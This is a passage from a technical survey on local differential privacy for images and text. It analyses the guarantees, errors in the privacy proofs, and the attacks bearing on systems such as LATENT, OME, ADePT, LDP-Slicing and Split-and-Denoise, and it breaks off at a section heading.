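Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, keep the full guarantee but change how the noise is distributed across directions in feature space. They start from the fact that only some of these directions affect a classifier's output. In a linear classifier with two classes, only movement toward or away from the boundary between them matters, so noise parallel to the boundary never changes the answer, however large it is.

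To find the important directions, the method takes a classifier trained on public data and computes its Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each feature, at many public images. Combining these tables gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an importance score γ. The phone rotates the features onto these directions, stretches the important ones, squeezes the others, clips the L1 norm of the result, and adds ordinary noise that is equal in all directions. Undoing the stretch and the rotation shrinks the noise along the important directions and magnifies it along the rest. The best noise level for a direction is proportional to γ^(−1/3), so a direction with eight times the importance score gets half the noise.

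The gain comes from using less of the L1 limit on features that the classifier ignores. Suppose the features are 0.3 and 0.7, the classifier uses only the first, the L1 limit is 1, and ε = 8. The plain method adds noise of scale 0.25 to both, and the ignored feature takes up most of the limit. If the phone first multiplies the first feature by 1.75 and the second by 0.25, they become 0.525 and 0.175. Their sum is 0.7, still within the limit, so the phone adds the same noise as before. After it undoes the scaling, the noise scale is 0.14 on the first feature and 1 on the second.

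The privacy guarantee follows from a few steps. The rotation, the stretching and the clipping limit are set from public data before the phone sees the photo. Clipping bounds the whole vector, the noise is calibrated to that bound, and undoing the stretch is post-processing. Stretching alone would achieve nothing, because it raises the sensitivity, and therefore the noise, by as much as the later shrinking removes. Clipping after the stretch produces the benefit, but it distorts many vectors.

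Ha and colleagues test this on 64 features of artificially brightened CIFAR-10 photos, which the classifier labels with 83.7% accuracy without noise. They combine their method with Laplace noise and with PrivUnit2, which sends a random direction that is more likely than not to lie near the true one.

| Whole-vector ε | Accuracy ceiling | Laplace | Laplace, reshaped | PrivUnit2 | PrivUnit2, reshaped |
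|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 11.1% | 16.1% | 22.3% | 37.5% |
| 7.5 | 99.5% | 11.8% | 19.9% | 29.3% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 12.5% | 24.2% | 36.2% | 58.4% |

Every figure is below the ceiling. At ε = 3.5, the budget Arden states for CIFAR-10, reshaped PrivUnit2 reaches 28.4% accuracy, while Arden reports 79.52%. The photos and networks differ, but most of that gap comes from protecting the whole vector instead of one number at a time.

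At ε = 7.5, the classifier is right half the time, and any attacker trying to pick the photo out of a million equally likely candidates succeeds at most 0.18% of the time.

Ha and colleagues also test variants of the method. Accuracy falls to about 10% without the stretching and clipping, or without the step that undoes the stretch, and a random rotation does no better. In the main experiment, the best clipping limit is so low that it shrinks about 90% of the public vectors, because this distortion reduces accuracy less than the extra noise needed under a looser limit. The gain for nonlinear classifiers has been shown experimentally but not proved, and the main experiments measure accuracy without running a reconstruction attack. The reshaping is also specific to one task, since the magnified directions would be too noisy for a second classifier that relied on them.

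To produce the 64 features, the device has to run all of ResNet-20, a complete image-recognition network, before adding the noise. Only a small classifier remains for the server. Arden split the network after three layers to spare the device this work, but a split that early produces tens of thousands of features, and correctly calibrated noise on that many features leaves the classifier little usable signal.

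## LATENT and ADePT: two mechanisms whose privacy proofs fail

Arden's ε is valid for a single feature, but the paper wrongly quotes it for the whole message. LATENT, a system for images, and ADePT, a system for text, were designed to protect the entire input. Both set their noise to match a supposed bound on everything the device sends, but both proofs contain an error, so the real budgets are larger than the stated ones.

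### How LATENT turns an image into bits

LATENT, introduced in *Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* (Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues, 2019), is mainly a way to train a classifier in the cloud on other people's photos. It splits an image-recognition network between the data owner's device and the server. The device runs the convolutional layers, which stay untrained, and flattens their output into a list of 9,216 numbers for an MNIST digit. It subtracts the numbers' mean, divides by their standard deviation, and writes each result as ten bits: one for the sign, four for the whole part and five for the fraction. The device then flips some of the resulting 92,160 bits at random before uploading them. CIFAR-10 photos, enlarged from 32 × 32 to 56 × 56 pixels, also give 92,160 bits.

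In the worst case, two photos differ in every bit. Ordinary randomised response therefore has to divide ε among all of them, and it keeps each bit with probability

p = e^(ε/92160) / (1 + e^(ε/92160)).

At ε = 0.5 the exponent is 0.0000054, and p is 0.5 plus a quarter of that, or 0.5 + 0.0000014. This satisfies 0.5-LDP for the whole image, but the noisy bits reveal almost nothing about it. If two photos differed in all 92,160 bits, the best possible test would identify which one was sent 50.03% of the time. Pooling many people's photos doesn't help. Across 6,000 noisy images of the same digit, the share of ones at a given position has a standard error of 0.0065, about 2,400 times the largest difference the true bits could make.

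### Utility enhancing randomization

Arachchige and colleagues recognised this problem and introduced a coefficient α to control the flipping. In their first version, a 0 stays a 0 with probability of about α/(1 + α), and a 1 stays a 1 with probability 1/(1 + α). With α = 7, seven in eight zeros survive, but seven in eight ones also turn into zeros. The scheme is still private, but it is also still useless, because the server sees a 1 about an eighth of the time whatever the true bit was.

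Their final version, "utility enhancing randomization", treats even and odd positions differently:

- At even positions, a 1 stays a 1 with probability α/(1 + α).
- At odd positions, a 1 stays a 1 with probability 1/(1 + α³).
- At every position, a 0 stays a 0 with probability αe^(ε/92160)/(1 + αe^(ε/92160)).

The LATENT paper sets α = 7 by default, the lowest value at which training converged reliably. It reports test accuracies of 96.37% on MNIST and 91.47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 2 the accuracies are slightly lower, 95.67% and 91.34%, despite the looser privacy budget.

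The ordinary networks that Arachchige and colleagues trained without noise reached 98.16% on MNIST and 78.75% on CIFAR-10, so the private system beat the non-private one by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the larger set of features and to 150,000 extra training images made by shifting, rotating and mirroring the originals. With the random bit flipping turned off, this set-up reached about 95%, which is surprisingly high for a classifier on top of untrained convolutional layers. Altered copies of the same photo may have ended up in both the training and the test data, so the MNIST figure is safer to rely on.

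### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof in Appendix F of the LATENT paper has four steps, which are easy to follow with α = 7. The factor e^(ε/92160) is so close to 1 that it can be left out until the end.

1. The device flips each bit independently. The ratio between a message's probabilities under two inputs is therefore a product of 92,160 ratios, one per bit.
2. Grouping the bits by position splits this product into an even half and an odd half, with 46,080 ratios each.
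3. Arachchige and colleagues bound every ratio by the expression [Pr(1→1)/Pr(1→0)] × [Pr(0→0)/Pr(0→1)]. At even positions this is 7 × 7 = 49. At odd positions it is (1/343) × 7 = 1/49.
4. The 46,080 factors of 49 cancel the 46,080 factors of 1/49. All that remains is e^(ε/92160) multiplied by itself 92,160 times, which is e^ε.

The first two steps are correct, but step 3 is wrong for the odd positions. Two inputs may have the same bit at a given position, which makes the ratio there exactly 1, so 1/49 cannot be an upper bound. The expression comes from a different encoding, in which each input is a string with a single 1. Two such strings differ in exactly two places, and the expression is the worst case for those two places together, whereas LATENT's strings can differ anywhere.

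The correct bound for each bit is the largest ratio between its two rows of probabilities:

| Position | A true 1 arrives as 1 | A true 0 arrives as 1 | Largest ratio | Cost in ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7 | ln 7 = 1.95 |
| Odd | 0.29% | 12.5% | 43 | ln 43 = 3.76 |

In general, the largest ratio is α at even positions and α² − α + 1 at odd ones. Suppose two inputs differ only in one even bit. With α = 7, a message with a 1 in that position is seven times as likely under one input as under the other, while 0.5-LDP allows a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, so a single bit is enough to break the guarantee. The odd positions leak more in the worst case, even though almost every 1 there becomes a 0. A 1 in the message at an odd position is 43 times as likely if the original bit was 0 as if it was 1.

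The problem is even easier to see at ε = 0, where LDP requires the message to have the same distribution for every input. Under utility enhancing randomization with α = 7, a bit in an even position still arrives correctly 87.5% of the time. The stated ε has almost no influence on the noise. Raising it from 0.5 to 10 changes the probability that a 0 becomes a 1 from 0.1249994 to 0.1249881. Arachchige and colleagues noticed that accuracy barely changes with ε and presented this as an advantage of the method.

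If two inputs differed in every bit, the losses would add up to 46,080 × (1.95 + 3.76), or about 263,000. Real photos differ in fewer bits, but even when two candidate photos differ in only ten even positions, the server can pick the right one 99.8% of the time. If ε were really 0.5, the server could do so at most 62% of the time.

### Test inputs and attacks

The accuracy ceiling applies only to a classifier that sees noised inputs, and Arachchige and colleagues do not say whether they flipped the bits of their test images. In one configuration they release only the server's trained layers for others to test, which suggests clean inputs. In another they release the whole network, including the randomising layer, which suggests noised ones. The training accuracies (98.97% on MNIST) do not show which they used, because a network can memorise noisy strings along with their labels.

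The 96.37% accuracy does not show that the method can classify a user's photo both accurately and privately. If the test images were noisy, that accuracy is impossible at ε = 0.5, where the ceiling for ten classes is 15.5%. If they were clean, the figure is for a service that receives users' features without noise. The algorithm also does not randomise the labels that the server needs for training, so a contributor's label would be unprotected even if the proof were sound.

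Arachchige and colleagues ran no reconstruction or other attacks on LATENT, so the case for its privacy rests entirely on the proof. A bit that arrives correctly 87.5% of the time can carry at most 0.46 bits of information, so the even positions alone can carry up to 21,000 bits, compared with 6,272 in an uncompressed MNIST image. This doesn't prove that the image is recoverable, because the features are not an efficient code for it, but the flipping leaves enough capacity to transmit it.

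### How the scheme spread

No refutation of LATENT's proof, or correction from its designers, appears to have been published. Surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Qin and Qiu both describe LATENT as LDP-compliant. Both give its sensitivity as l × r but define r as the number of layers in the network, when it is the number of flattened features. This error makes the sensitivity look thousands of times smaller than it is.

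Several of LATENT's designers reused the scheme for federated learning in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning* (Chamikara, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which sets α = 10 and ε = 0.5. The even and odd factors cancel in its proof as before. Its theorem adds the condition that the bit positions be "equally distributed". If this means that the two inputs differ equally often at even and odd positions, the proof still fails. Suppose one input has a 1 at an even position and a 0 at an odd position, and the other has the reverse. A message with a 1 in both positions is 10 × 91 = 910 times as likely under the first input.

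*Towards Differentially Private Text Representations* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same flipping probabilities in a method for text called Optimized Multiple Encoding (OME). OME encodes each number in a sentence's representation as ten bits and uses a coefficient λ in place of α. At λ = 1, it is ordinary randomised response, and with ε = 1 a classifier for seven types of request is right 13% of the time, about the level of guessing. At λ = 100 and the same ε, the classifier is right 91.35% of the time, against 94.17% without noise. This accuracy comes from the even bits, which make up half of the string and each reach the server unchanged 99% of the time.

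An attack has since contradicted OME's stated budget, although its designers drew a different conclusion. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest server that tries to determine whether a particular photo is in a client's training data. The server makes many noisy copies of the photo, trains one neuron to respond only to them, and sends the client a model containing that neuron. If the client's update shows that the neuron responded, the photo was probably in the training data.

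Against OME, this attack succeeds about 90% of the time on CelebA (a collection of celebrity faces) and CIFAR-10, and more than 95% of the time on ImageNet photos. The rate hardly changes for ε between 1 and 10. The server is choosing between two equally likely answers, so a true ε of 1 would limit its success rate to 73%. OME's failure to provide ε = 1 explains these results better than Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation, which is that LDP gives weak protection in federated learning. Against BitRand, whose noise does respond to ε, the same attack succeeds about 80% of the time on CelebA at ε = 5 and 99% at ε = 10.

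### A check that needs no attack

Solved for ε, the accuracy ceiling gives the smallest whole-input budget consistent with a reported accuracy A on K equally common classes:

ε ≥ ln[A(K − 1)/(1 − A)].

The table applies this to the figures above, on the assumption that the test inputs were noised. Lyu and colleagues don't specify this either.

| System and task | Stated ε | Reported accuracy | Ceiling at stated ε | Smallest possible ε |
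|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATENT, MNIST (10 classes) | 0.5 | 96.37% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| LATENT, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.5 | 91.47% | 15.5% | 4.6 |
| OME, type of request (7 classes) | 0.5 | 91.28% | 21.6% | 4.1 |

The last column gives only lower bounds on the privacy budgets, and the true budgets are far higher. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a proof is correct, because a heavily noised message can give low accuracy even when the proof is faulty. ADePT, for example, passes despite a small error in its proof.

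### ADePT: the wrong kind of distance

ADePT rewrites a sentence so that the result can be shared in place of the original. Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy (2021), in *ADePT*, use an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses a sentence into a list of n numbers, r, and whose decoder turns such a list back into a sentence. Between the two, ADePT shrinks r if its L2 norm (its ordinary length) exceeds a limit C, and adds noise to each number:

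r′ = r · min(1, C/‖r‖₂) + noise.

The rewritten sentence has the same privacy guarantee as r′, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. With a small enough privacy budget, a rewritten sentence that requests a flight from Tacoma to San Jose could just as easily have come from a request for a flight from Phoenix to San Diego.

Krishna and colleagues set the scale of the Laplace noise to 2C/ε because they take 2C to be the largest possible L1 distance between two points in a sphere of radius C. But 2C is the largest L2 distance, and the L1 distance, which Laplace noise depends on, can be larger. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, gives a counterexample with n = 2, using the vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3). Both have length 0.94C, so clipping does not change them. Their L1 distance is 8C/3, so the ratio between the probabilities of a message can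 reach e^(4ε/3), which is more than e^ε.

The worst pair of vectors has C/√n in every coordinate of one and −C/√n in every coordinate of the other. Their L1 distance is n × 2C/√n = 2C√n, so the true budget is √n times the stated one. Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of their encoder's output, but for typical sizes of 32 to 1,024 numbers, Habernal puts the true sensitivity at about 6 to 32 times the claimed one. Habernal wrote to Krishna and colleagues several times to check that the clipping formula was not a typo, and got no reply.

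The trained model and its value of C were not available, so Habernal simulated the encoder to estimate how many texts the error affects. The simulation drew 10,000 random vectors, clipped them, and counted how many pairs were more than 2C apart in L1 distance. Even with 32 dimensions, nearly all pairs exceeded that distance, and Habernal concludes that the share of unprotected texts could easily reach 100%. Real encoder outputs may be distributed differently, although one of the two simulated distributions was chosen to favour ADePT.

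Two vectors can violate the privacy bound and still be hard to tell apart. With n = 1,024 and a stated ε of 1, the true ε for the worst pair of vectors is 32, but the difference is spread thinly over all the coordinates, and the best possible test is right about 69% of the time. A true ε of 1 would allow 73%, so no accuracy figure could reveal this error. The guarantee still fails on individual messages, because about 31% of them favour the true vector by more than the promised factor of e. With a failure probability δ of 10^-5, the ε for this pair is about 4.4. Habernal sketches an attack on ADePT but does not run it.

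Habernal proposes either clipping the L1 norm or keeping the L2 clipping and raising the noise scale to 2C√n/ε. Both repairs greatly increase the noise relative to the signal, so the accuracies that Krishna and colleagues report would fall. This error does not affect ADePT's Gaussian version, because the scale of Gaussian noise is set by the L2 distance.

*DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) uses a copy of ADePT with the corrected noise scale as a baseline, but this copy may leak private text in another way. The developers first trained the autoencoder on the task's own texts, with clipping but without noise. The decoder may therefore reproduce private sentences from its training data, and the post-processing guarantee does not cover a decoder trained on private data.

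*Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) finds a similar L1 sensitivity error in two earlier papers on other text encoders, one of them a separate 2020 paper by Lyu and others. Both papers rescale the D numbers of a text's representation to lie between 0 and 1 and give the L1 sensitivity as 1. The vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in every coordinate, so the true sensitivity is D. For a representation of 768 numbers, a stated ε of 1 is actually an ε of 768 for the whole text.

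## LDP-Slicing: noise on the pixels of a face

*LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) describes a system for photos, applied mainly to face recognition. It claims less than LATENT and ADePT, which claim to protect a whole input and fail to. Its proof covers only one pixel at a time and is nearly right. The phone sends a noisy picture of the usual size and format, so the server can train a standard recognition network on such pictures.

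### From a pixel to a noisy pixel

The device works on three channels: Y for brightness (luma), and Cb and Cr for colour. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 in each channel.

1. The device removes the coarse picture. A Haar wavelet transform splits each channel into a half-size blurred copy and three sets of fine detail. The device sets the blurred copy to zero and transforms back, which amounts to subtracting from each pixel the average of its 2 × 2 block. People recognise faces largely by broad shapes, while recognition networks can work from fine detail.
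2. It writes each value as eight bits, so a pixel has 24. The bits at one position across the whole image form a bit plane.
3. It divides the pixel's budget among the 24 bits. Each bit has a weight W, which is its place value (128 down to 1), multiplied by 4 if it belongs to Y. The device minimises the sum of W/ε over the bits, a stand-in for the total distortion, and the solution gives each bit a share proportional to √W.
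4. It applies randomised response to each bit, keeping it with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) for that bit's own ε.
5. It puts the noisy bits back together into an ordinary image.

If a block has luma values of 200, 190, 180 and 170, the average is 185, and subtracting it turns the first pixel into 15. These differences can be negative, so they need shifting into the range from 0 to 255. If the device adds 128, the first pixel becomes 143, or 10001111 in binary. At the default budget of 20 per pixel, luma gets 10 and each colour channel gets 5.

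| Place value | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 3.12 | 2.21 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Chance of arriving unchanged | 95.8% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 75.1% | 68.6% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One possible result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here two bits flip, which is about the average, and the server receives 174 instead of 143. Over many draws, the received luma value has a standard deviation of about 35.

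### Accuracy

Cao and colleagues test face recognition on four benchmarks. In each, the model must decide whether two photos show the same person, so guessing scores 50%. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) contains ordinary news photos, CPLFW varies the pose, and CALFW and AgeDB-30 pair photos taken years apart. The baselines are ArcFace without noise, MinusFace, which hides the face but has no formal guarantee, and two methods with differential privacy.

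| Method | Stated ε | LFW | CALFW | CPLFW | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | none | 99.77% | 96.05% | 92.77% | 97.88% |
| MinusFace | none | 99.78% | 95.90% | 91.90% | 97.57% |
| PEEP | 5 per component of a compressed face | 98.41% | 90.06% | 79.58% | 87.47% |
| DCTDP | 0.5 on average per frequency coefficient | 99.48% | 93.47% | 90.60% | 94.37% |
| LDP-Slicing | 20 per pixel | 99.75% | 96.02% | 91.08% | 96.68% |

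The uneven split of the budget accounts for much of the accuracy. When the same budget of 20 is divided equally among the 24 bits, accuracy on AgeDB-30 falls to 89.82%. The wavelet step lowers accuracy on AgeDB-30 from 96.90% to 96.68%.

Cao and colleagues train an image classifier from scratch on noised photos. It reaches 80.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.55% on CIFAR-100, apparently at the default budget. DP-SGD, the standard way of training with central differential privacy, adds noise to the training updates instead. LDP-Slicing is more accurate than DP-SGD at every ε up to 12 on CIFAR-10 and at every ε tested on CIFAR-100. But DP-SGD's ε limits the effect of an entire training photo and its label on the finished model, while LDP-Slicing's ε covers one pixel. At 12 per pixel, a CIFAR photo of 1,024 pixels has a whole-image budget of 12,288.

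### What a budget of 20 covers

A budget of ε = 20 is loose even for one pixel. An attacker choosing between two luma values that differ in the top bit is right 95.8% of the time from that bit alone. K-ary randomised response over all 16.7 million possible colours of a pixel would also satisfy the guarantee at ε = 20, and it would send the exact colour 96.7% of the time. This older mechanism does add heavy noise to pixels at small budgets, which is how Cao and colleagues motivate LDP-Slicing, but at 20 it would leave nearly the whole photo intact. Any protection LDP-Slicing gives at this setting comes from how it spreads the noise over the bits and from the wavelet step, and the stated ε doesn't account for either.

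The guarantee also applies to pixels after the wavelet step, and it is weaker for the original pixels. Cao and colleagues say that the step uses no privacy budget because it is public and deterministic, and that the guarantee therefore extends to the original pixels. That would be true if the unit of protection were the whole image, but it isn't true for single pixels, because subtracting the block average spreads each original pixel over four values. Suppose three luma values in a block are 100 and the fourth changes from 98 to 102. If the device adds 128 and rounds down, the four results change from 128, 128, 128 and 126 to 127, 127, 127 and 129, which flips all 32 bits. If all three channels change this way, the total privacy loss is 4 × 20 = 80, so the budget for an original pixel is 80.

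Cao and colleagues convert DCTDP's budget to at most 94.5 per pixel and conclude that LDP-Slicing is about 4.7 times stricter. With LDP-Slicing's budget at 80 per pixel, the ratio is about 1.2, although DCTDP's figure would also rise if its enlargement of the photo blends neighbouring pixels.

The faces are 112 × 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all, so the whole-face budget at the default setting is 250,880.

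| ε per pixel | Whole-face ε | Top luma bit arrives unchanged | AgeDB-30 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,544 | 53.9% | 50.95% | 52.88% |
| 2.4 | 30,106 | 59.3% | 54.12% | 53.62% |
| 5.2 | 65,229 | 69.3% | 68.89% | 89.31% |
| 12 | 150,528 | 86.7% | 93.70% | 99.30% |
| 20 | 250,880 | 95.8% | 96.68% | 99.75% |
| 58 | 727,552 | 99.99% | 97.45% | 99.77% |

Face recognition is close to guessing at ε = 1 and 2.4, the only budgets in the table that would give a single pixel much protection.

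### Neighbouring pixels give each other away

Pixel-level LDP limits what a pixel's own noisy bits reveal about it, but not what its neighbours' bits reveal. For example, DP Snow, an older method for anonymising faces, replaces a random share of the pixels with grey. A grey pixel carries no information about its original value, but in a sharp photo that value is usually close to the average of the eight pixels around it. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) uses this average to fill the grey pixels back in.

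An attacker can also recover noisy bits by combining neighbouring pixels. At ε = 5.2 per pixel, the noise leaves the top luma bit unchanged 69% of the time. If 25 neighbouring pixels share a top bit, as they often do on a cheek or forehead, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. The 25 pixels' privacy budgets add up for that shared bit. A trained denoiser can combine pixels far more flexibly, because it learns from public faces which pixels tend to have related values.

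Cao and colleagues argue the reverse, that flipping each pixel's bits independently breaks up the spatial patterns on which identity depends. But independent errors are the easiest kind to average out, and the patterns in the original remain. The wavelet step is a better defence because it removes the smooth part of the picture, where neighbouring pixels are most alike, but it leaves other regularities. The four values in each block add to zero before rounding, so any three determine the fourth, and an edge such as the jawline runs through many blocks. The recognition network evidently uses such regularities, since it scores 89.31% on LFW at ε = 5.2.

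Todt and colleagues tested how far an attacker can exploit this across 15 anonymisation methods. They trained an autoencoder on pairs of clear and anonymised photos of 4,500 people, used it to restore anonymised photos of 300 others, and passed the restored faces to ordinary recognition systems. Eleven of the methods were at least partly reversible. The systems matched the restored faces to clear photos with an average accuracy of 49.2% across all 15 methods.

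### The attacks on LDP-Slicing

In Cao and colleagues' identity-distinguishing attack, the attacker holds a noised photo and a public photo and must decide whether they show the same person. Cao and colleagues train a classifier for this task and report its advantage, which is its success rate minus 50%. The advantage against LDP-Slicing is 4.5 percentage points on LFW, 3.87 on CALFW, 1.62 on CPLFW and 0.42 on AgeDB-30. The advantage against DCTDP on the same datasets, in the same order, is 12.58, 10.92, 10.36 and 5.65 points.

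These figures greatly understate the risk. The server already has a network that decides whether two noised photos show the same person, and at ε = 20 it is right 99.75% of the time on LFW. An attacker can add the same kind of noise to the public photo and give both noised photos to that network. The advantage on LFW is then nearly 50 points, the maximum. Cao and colleagues also give a theoretical cap on the advantage, ½ · tanh(ε/2), but they derive it for a single pixel, and at ε = 20 the cap is also 50 points.

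No change to the noise would fix this. A server that has to recognise a person will be able to recognise that person. What the noise might hide is the person's appearance, and the reconstruction attacks bear on that:

- In the white-box attack, a denoiser with a separate module for each bit plane guesses the original bits, and a second network then guesses the missing coarse picture. Cao and colleagues trained both on public faces. They found no recognisable face in the output at medium and low budgets.
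- In the black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm but can run photos through it, and trains one network on the resulting pairs. It recovered nearly identifiable faces from DCTDP. The faces it recovered from LDP-Slicing stayed highly distorted, even at ε = 58.
- Map²V, an attack that uses a pretrained generator of faces, recovered some features from the competing methods but failed on LDP-Slicing.

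Cao and colleagues show the reconstructions only as sample pictures, without a similarity score or a recognition test. The failure at ε = 58 is hard to attribute to the noise. At that budget the flips move a luma value by only about 6 levels out of 255, which by itself would give a PSNR above 30 decibels for brightness. The noised images average 9.94 decibels, so most of the difference from the original must come from removing the coarse picture. Cao and colleagues note that others have reversed this kind of removal. The attacks are good evidence that an off-the-shelf network doesn't undo the wavelet step, but much weaker evidence about the noise.

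### The case for protecting pixels

The practical argument for a pixel-level guarantee is that noise calibrated to a whole photo leaves almost nothing to classify. Earlier LDP methods for images avoided this by using short lists of features, which tie the user to one task. LDP-Slicing needs no training on the device, takes 5.5 milliseconds for a face on an Apple M4 chip, and sends a standard image, while DCTDP sends 63 times as much data.

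Cao and colleagues also contrast their guarantee with InstaHide, a well-known scheme that had none. InstaHide mixed private photos with public ones and relied on the results looking scrambled, and other researchers later reconstructed the photos almost perfectly. A pixel-level guarantee can't fail in that way, since it holds against any attacker and for any model trained on the noisy images, but the protection it guarantees is weak. Cao and colleagues accept that adding up the budgets over all pixels gives a loose bound for the whole face, and they are right that 250,880 is a worst case, because real faces don't differ in every bit.

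A user might want to hide a small detail, such as a mole, from someone who already knows the rest of the face. A mole of 2 × 2 pixels that fills one wavelet block has a total budget of 4 at ε = 1 per pixel, which gives modest protection, and a budget of 80 at ε = 20.

### Predicting accuracy before adding noise

LDP-Slicing's accuracies come from experiments that a designer must rerun after changing ε. A designer can calculate Zheng's lower bound in advance, once they know how much error the classifier tolerates. To measure this tolerance without knowing how the classifier works, Zheng draws random points from a box around the input and checks whether the answer changes. About 18,000 points are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the classifier gives the same answer on at least 98% of the box. The method then searches for the largest box that passes and extends each side separately as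 far as possible.

In the single-number example, where the classifier tolerates an error of 0.3, Laplace noise needs an ε of at least 5.4 to guarantee 80% accuracy. Zheng gives 5.2, which yields 79%. The piecewise mechanism needs an ε of only 1.8.

In one case study, a classifier predicts strokes from patient records in which only age and body-mass index receive noise. For a 79-year-old patient, the prediction stays the same as long as the noisy age is in the top 37% of its range, whatever the noisy body-mass index. The guarantee is the probability that the noisy age falls in that range, and it closely matches the measured accuracy.

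Images are much harder. On MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, the guarantee for the best mechanism starts to rise noticeably only above ε = 4 per pixel, or 196 for the image, though measured accuracy is much higher than the guarantee at small budgets. Those tests also use a failure probability δ of 0.1, so the device sends the raw image one time in ten. The method fails for a face of 12,544 pixels, because even if each pixel stayed within its safe range 99.9% of the time, all of them would do so together only 0.0004% of the time. The calculation also doesn't account for retraining the network on noisy images, which Cao and colleagues do.

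### Noise on training photos

*Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020) tests whether LDP noise on training data protects people as well as central noise added during training. It attacks the finished models with membership inference, trying to tell whether a given record was in the training data, as in the attack on OME. The black-box attacker sees only the model's predictions and trains imitation models to learn how the model behaves on records it was trained on. The white-box attacker also sees the model's internals and already knows half of the training records. The paper measures the attacks' success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

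The table shows the budgets at which the attacks fell to guessing. The local budgets cover a whole record.

| Data | Local ε | Central ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays (up to 6,382 yes/no features) | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Shopping carts (600 yes/no features) | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Researchers' collaboration networks | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| LFW faces (250 × 250 pixels) | 6,250 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

Bernau and colleagues found that LDP gave a better trade-off between accuracy and attack success than central noise on some of the shopping-cart tasks, while central noise did better on faces. They conclude that ε alone can't be used to choose between the two, and that LDP is a sound alternative despite its very large privacy budgets.

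The face result needs two corrections. Bernau and colleagues print a noise scale of 255 × 250/ε for each pixel, which is 637,500 at their strongest setting, ε = 0.1, for pixels that range up to 255. If they used that formula, the whole-image budget was about 25, and the 6,250 in the table is 250 times too high. The attack also failed at that setting for the trivial reason that the network had learned nothing about its training photos that could leak. At the three strongest noise levels, it identified only 13% to 25% of those photos correctly, roughly what it would get by always naming the most common person.

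Membership inference also tests a different attacker from the one LDP is meant to stop. It measures what an attacker can learn from the finished model, whereas the attacker under LDP is the server, which holds the noised photos. A low AUC therefore doesn't show how well the server could restore a face.

Later work has extended the comparison but has not settled that question. *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference* (2022) applies local and central noise to variational autoencoders, which generate new data resembling their training data. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (Flamich, Güner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. It follows LDP-Slicing's training procedure on CIFAR-10, with privacy budgets from 1 to 256 per pixel, or 1,024 to 262,144 per photo.

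Random noise hardly compresses, a problem that LDP-Slicing leaves unsolved. Flamich and colleagues address it by having the phone and the server generate the same list of random samples from a shared seed. The phone sends only the list number of a sample that could pass for a noisy version of the photo, and a diffusion model on the server cleans up that sample. A classifier trained on the resulting photos is as accurate as one trained on photos with ordinary Laplace noise at the same per-pixel ε, and the photos take up only 3% to 11% as many bits. Flamich and colleagues ran no attack to see what the server could recover.

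## Split-and-Denoise: noise on the word vectors sent to a language model

Split-and-Denoise sets its privacy budget for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as a unit, rather than for each pixel as LDP-Slicing does. The budget depends on which other token might have been there instead. Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024) designed it for services that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, which customers then feed to their own classifiers. Split-and-Denoise sends a noisy vector for every token, whereas ADePT compressed a whole sentence into one vector before adding noise.

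### Four steps

The first layer of a language model is a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In BERT Base, a widely used model for analysing text, each vector has 768 numbers. The user's device keeps a copy of this table, and the server runs the rest of the model.

1. The device looks up the vector of each token in the text.
2. It adds random noise to each vector. If the result is longer than the longest vector in the table, the device shortens it to that length. It then uploads the noisy vectors.
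3. The server runs them through the model and returns one embedding, which the noise has distorted.
4. The device feeds this embedding, the noisy vectors and the noise itself into a small local model, the denoiser. The denoiser estimates the embedding that the server would have returned without noise.

The server trains the denoiser in advance on nearly 100,000 samples from 20 public datasets. For each sample, it computes the embedding with and without noise, then adjusts the denoiser to bring the noisy embedding close to the noise-free one. Training took between 3 and 30 hours on one graphics card, depending on the size of the language model.

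Denoising on the user's device doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee limits what the server can learn from the message, and the device sends nothing after step 2. The post-processing rule doesn't apply, since the denoiser uses the true text again, but the rule isn't needed while the result stays on the device. The denoiser is trained on public text and contains nothing about the user. If the user forwards the denoised embedding to another service, the noise doesn't protect that second message.

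### The noise and the guarantee

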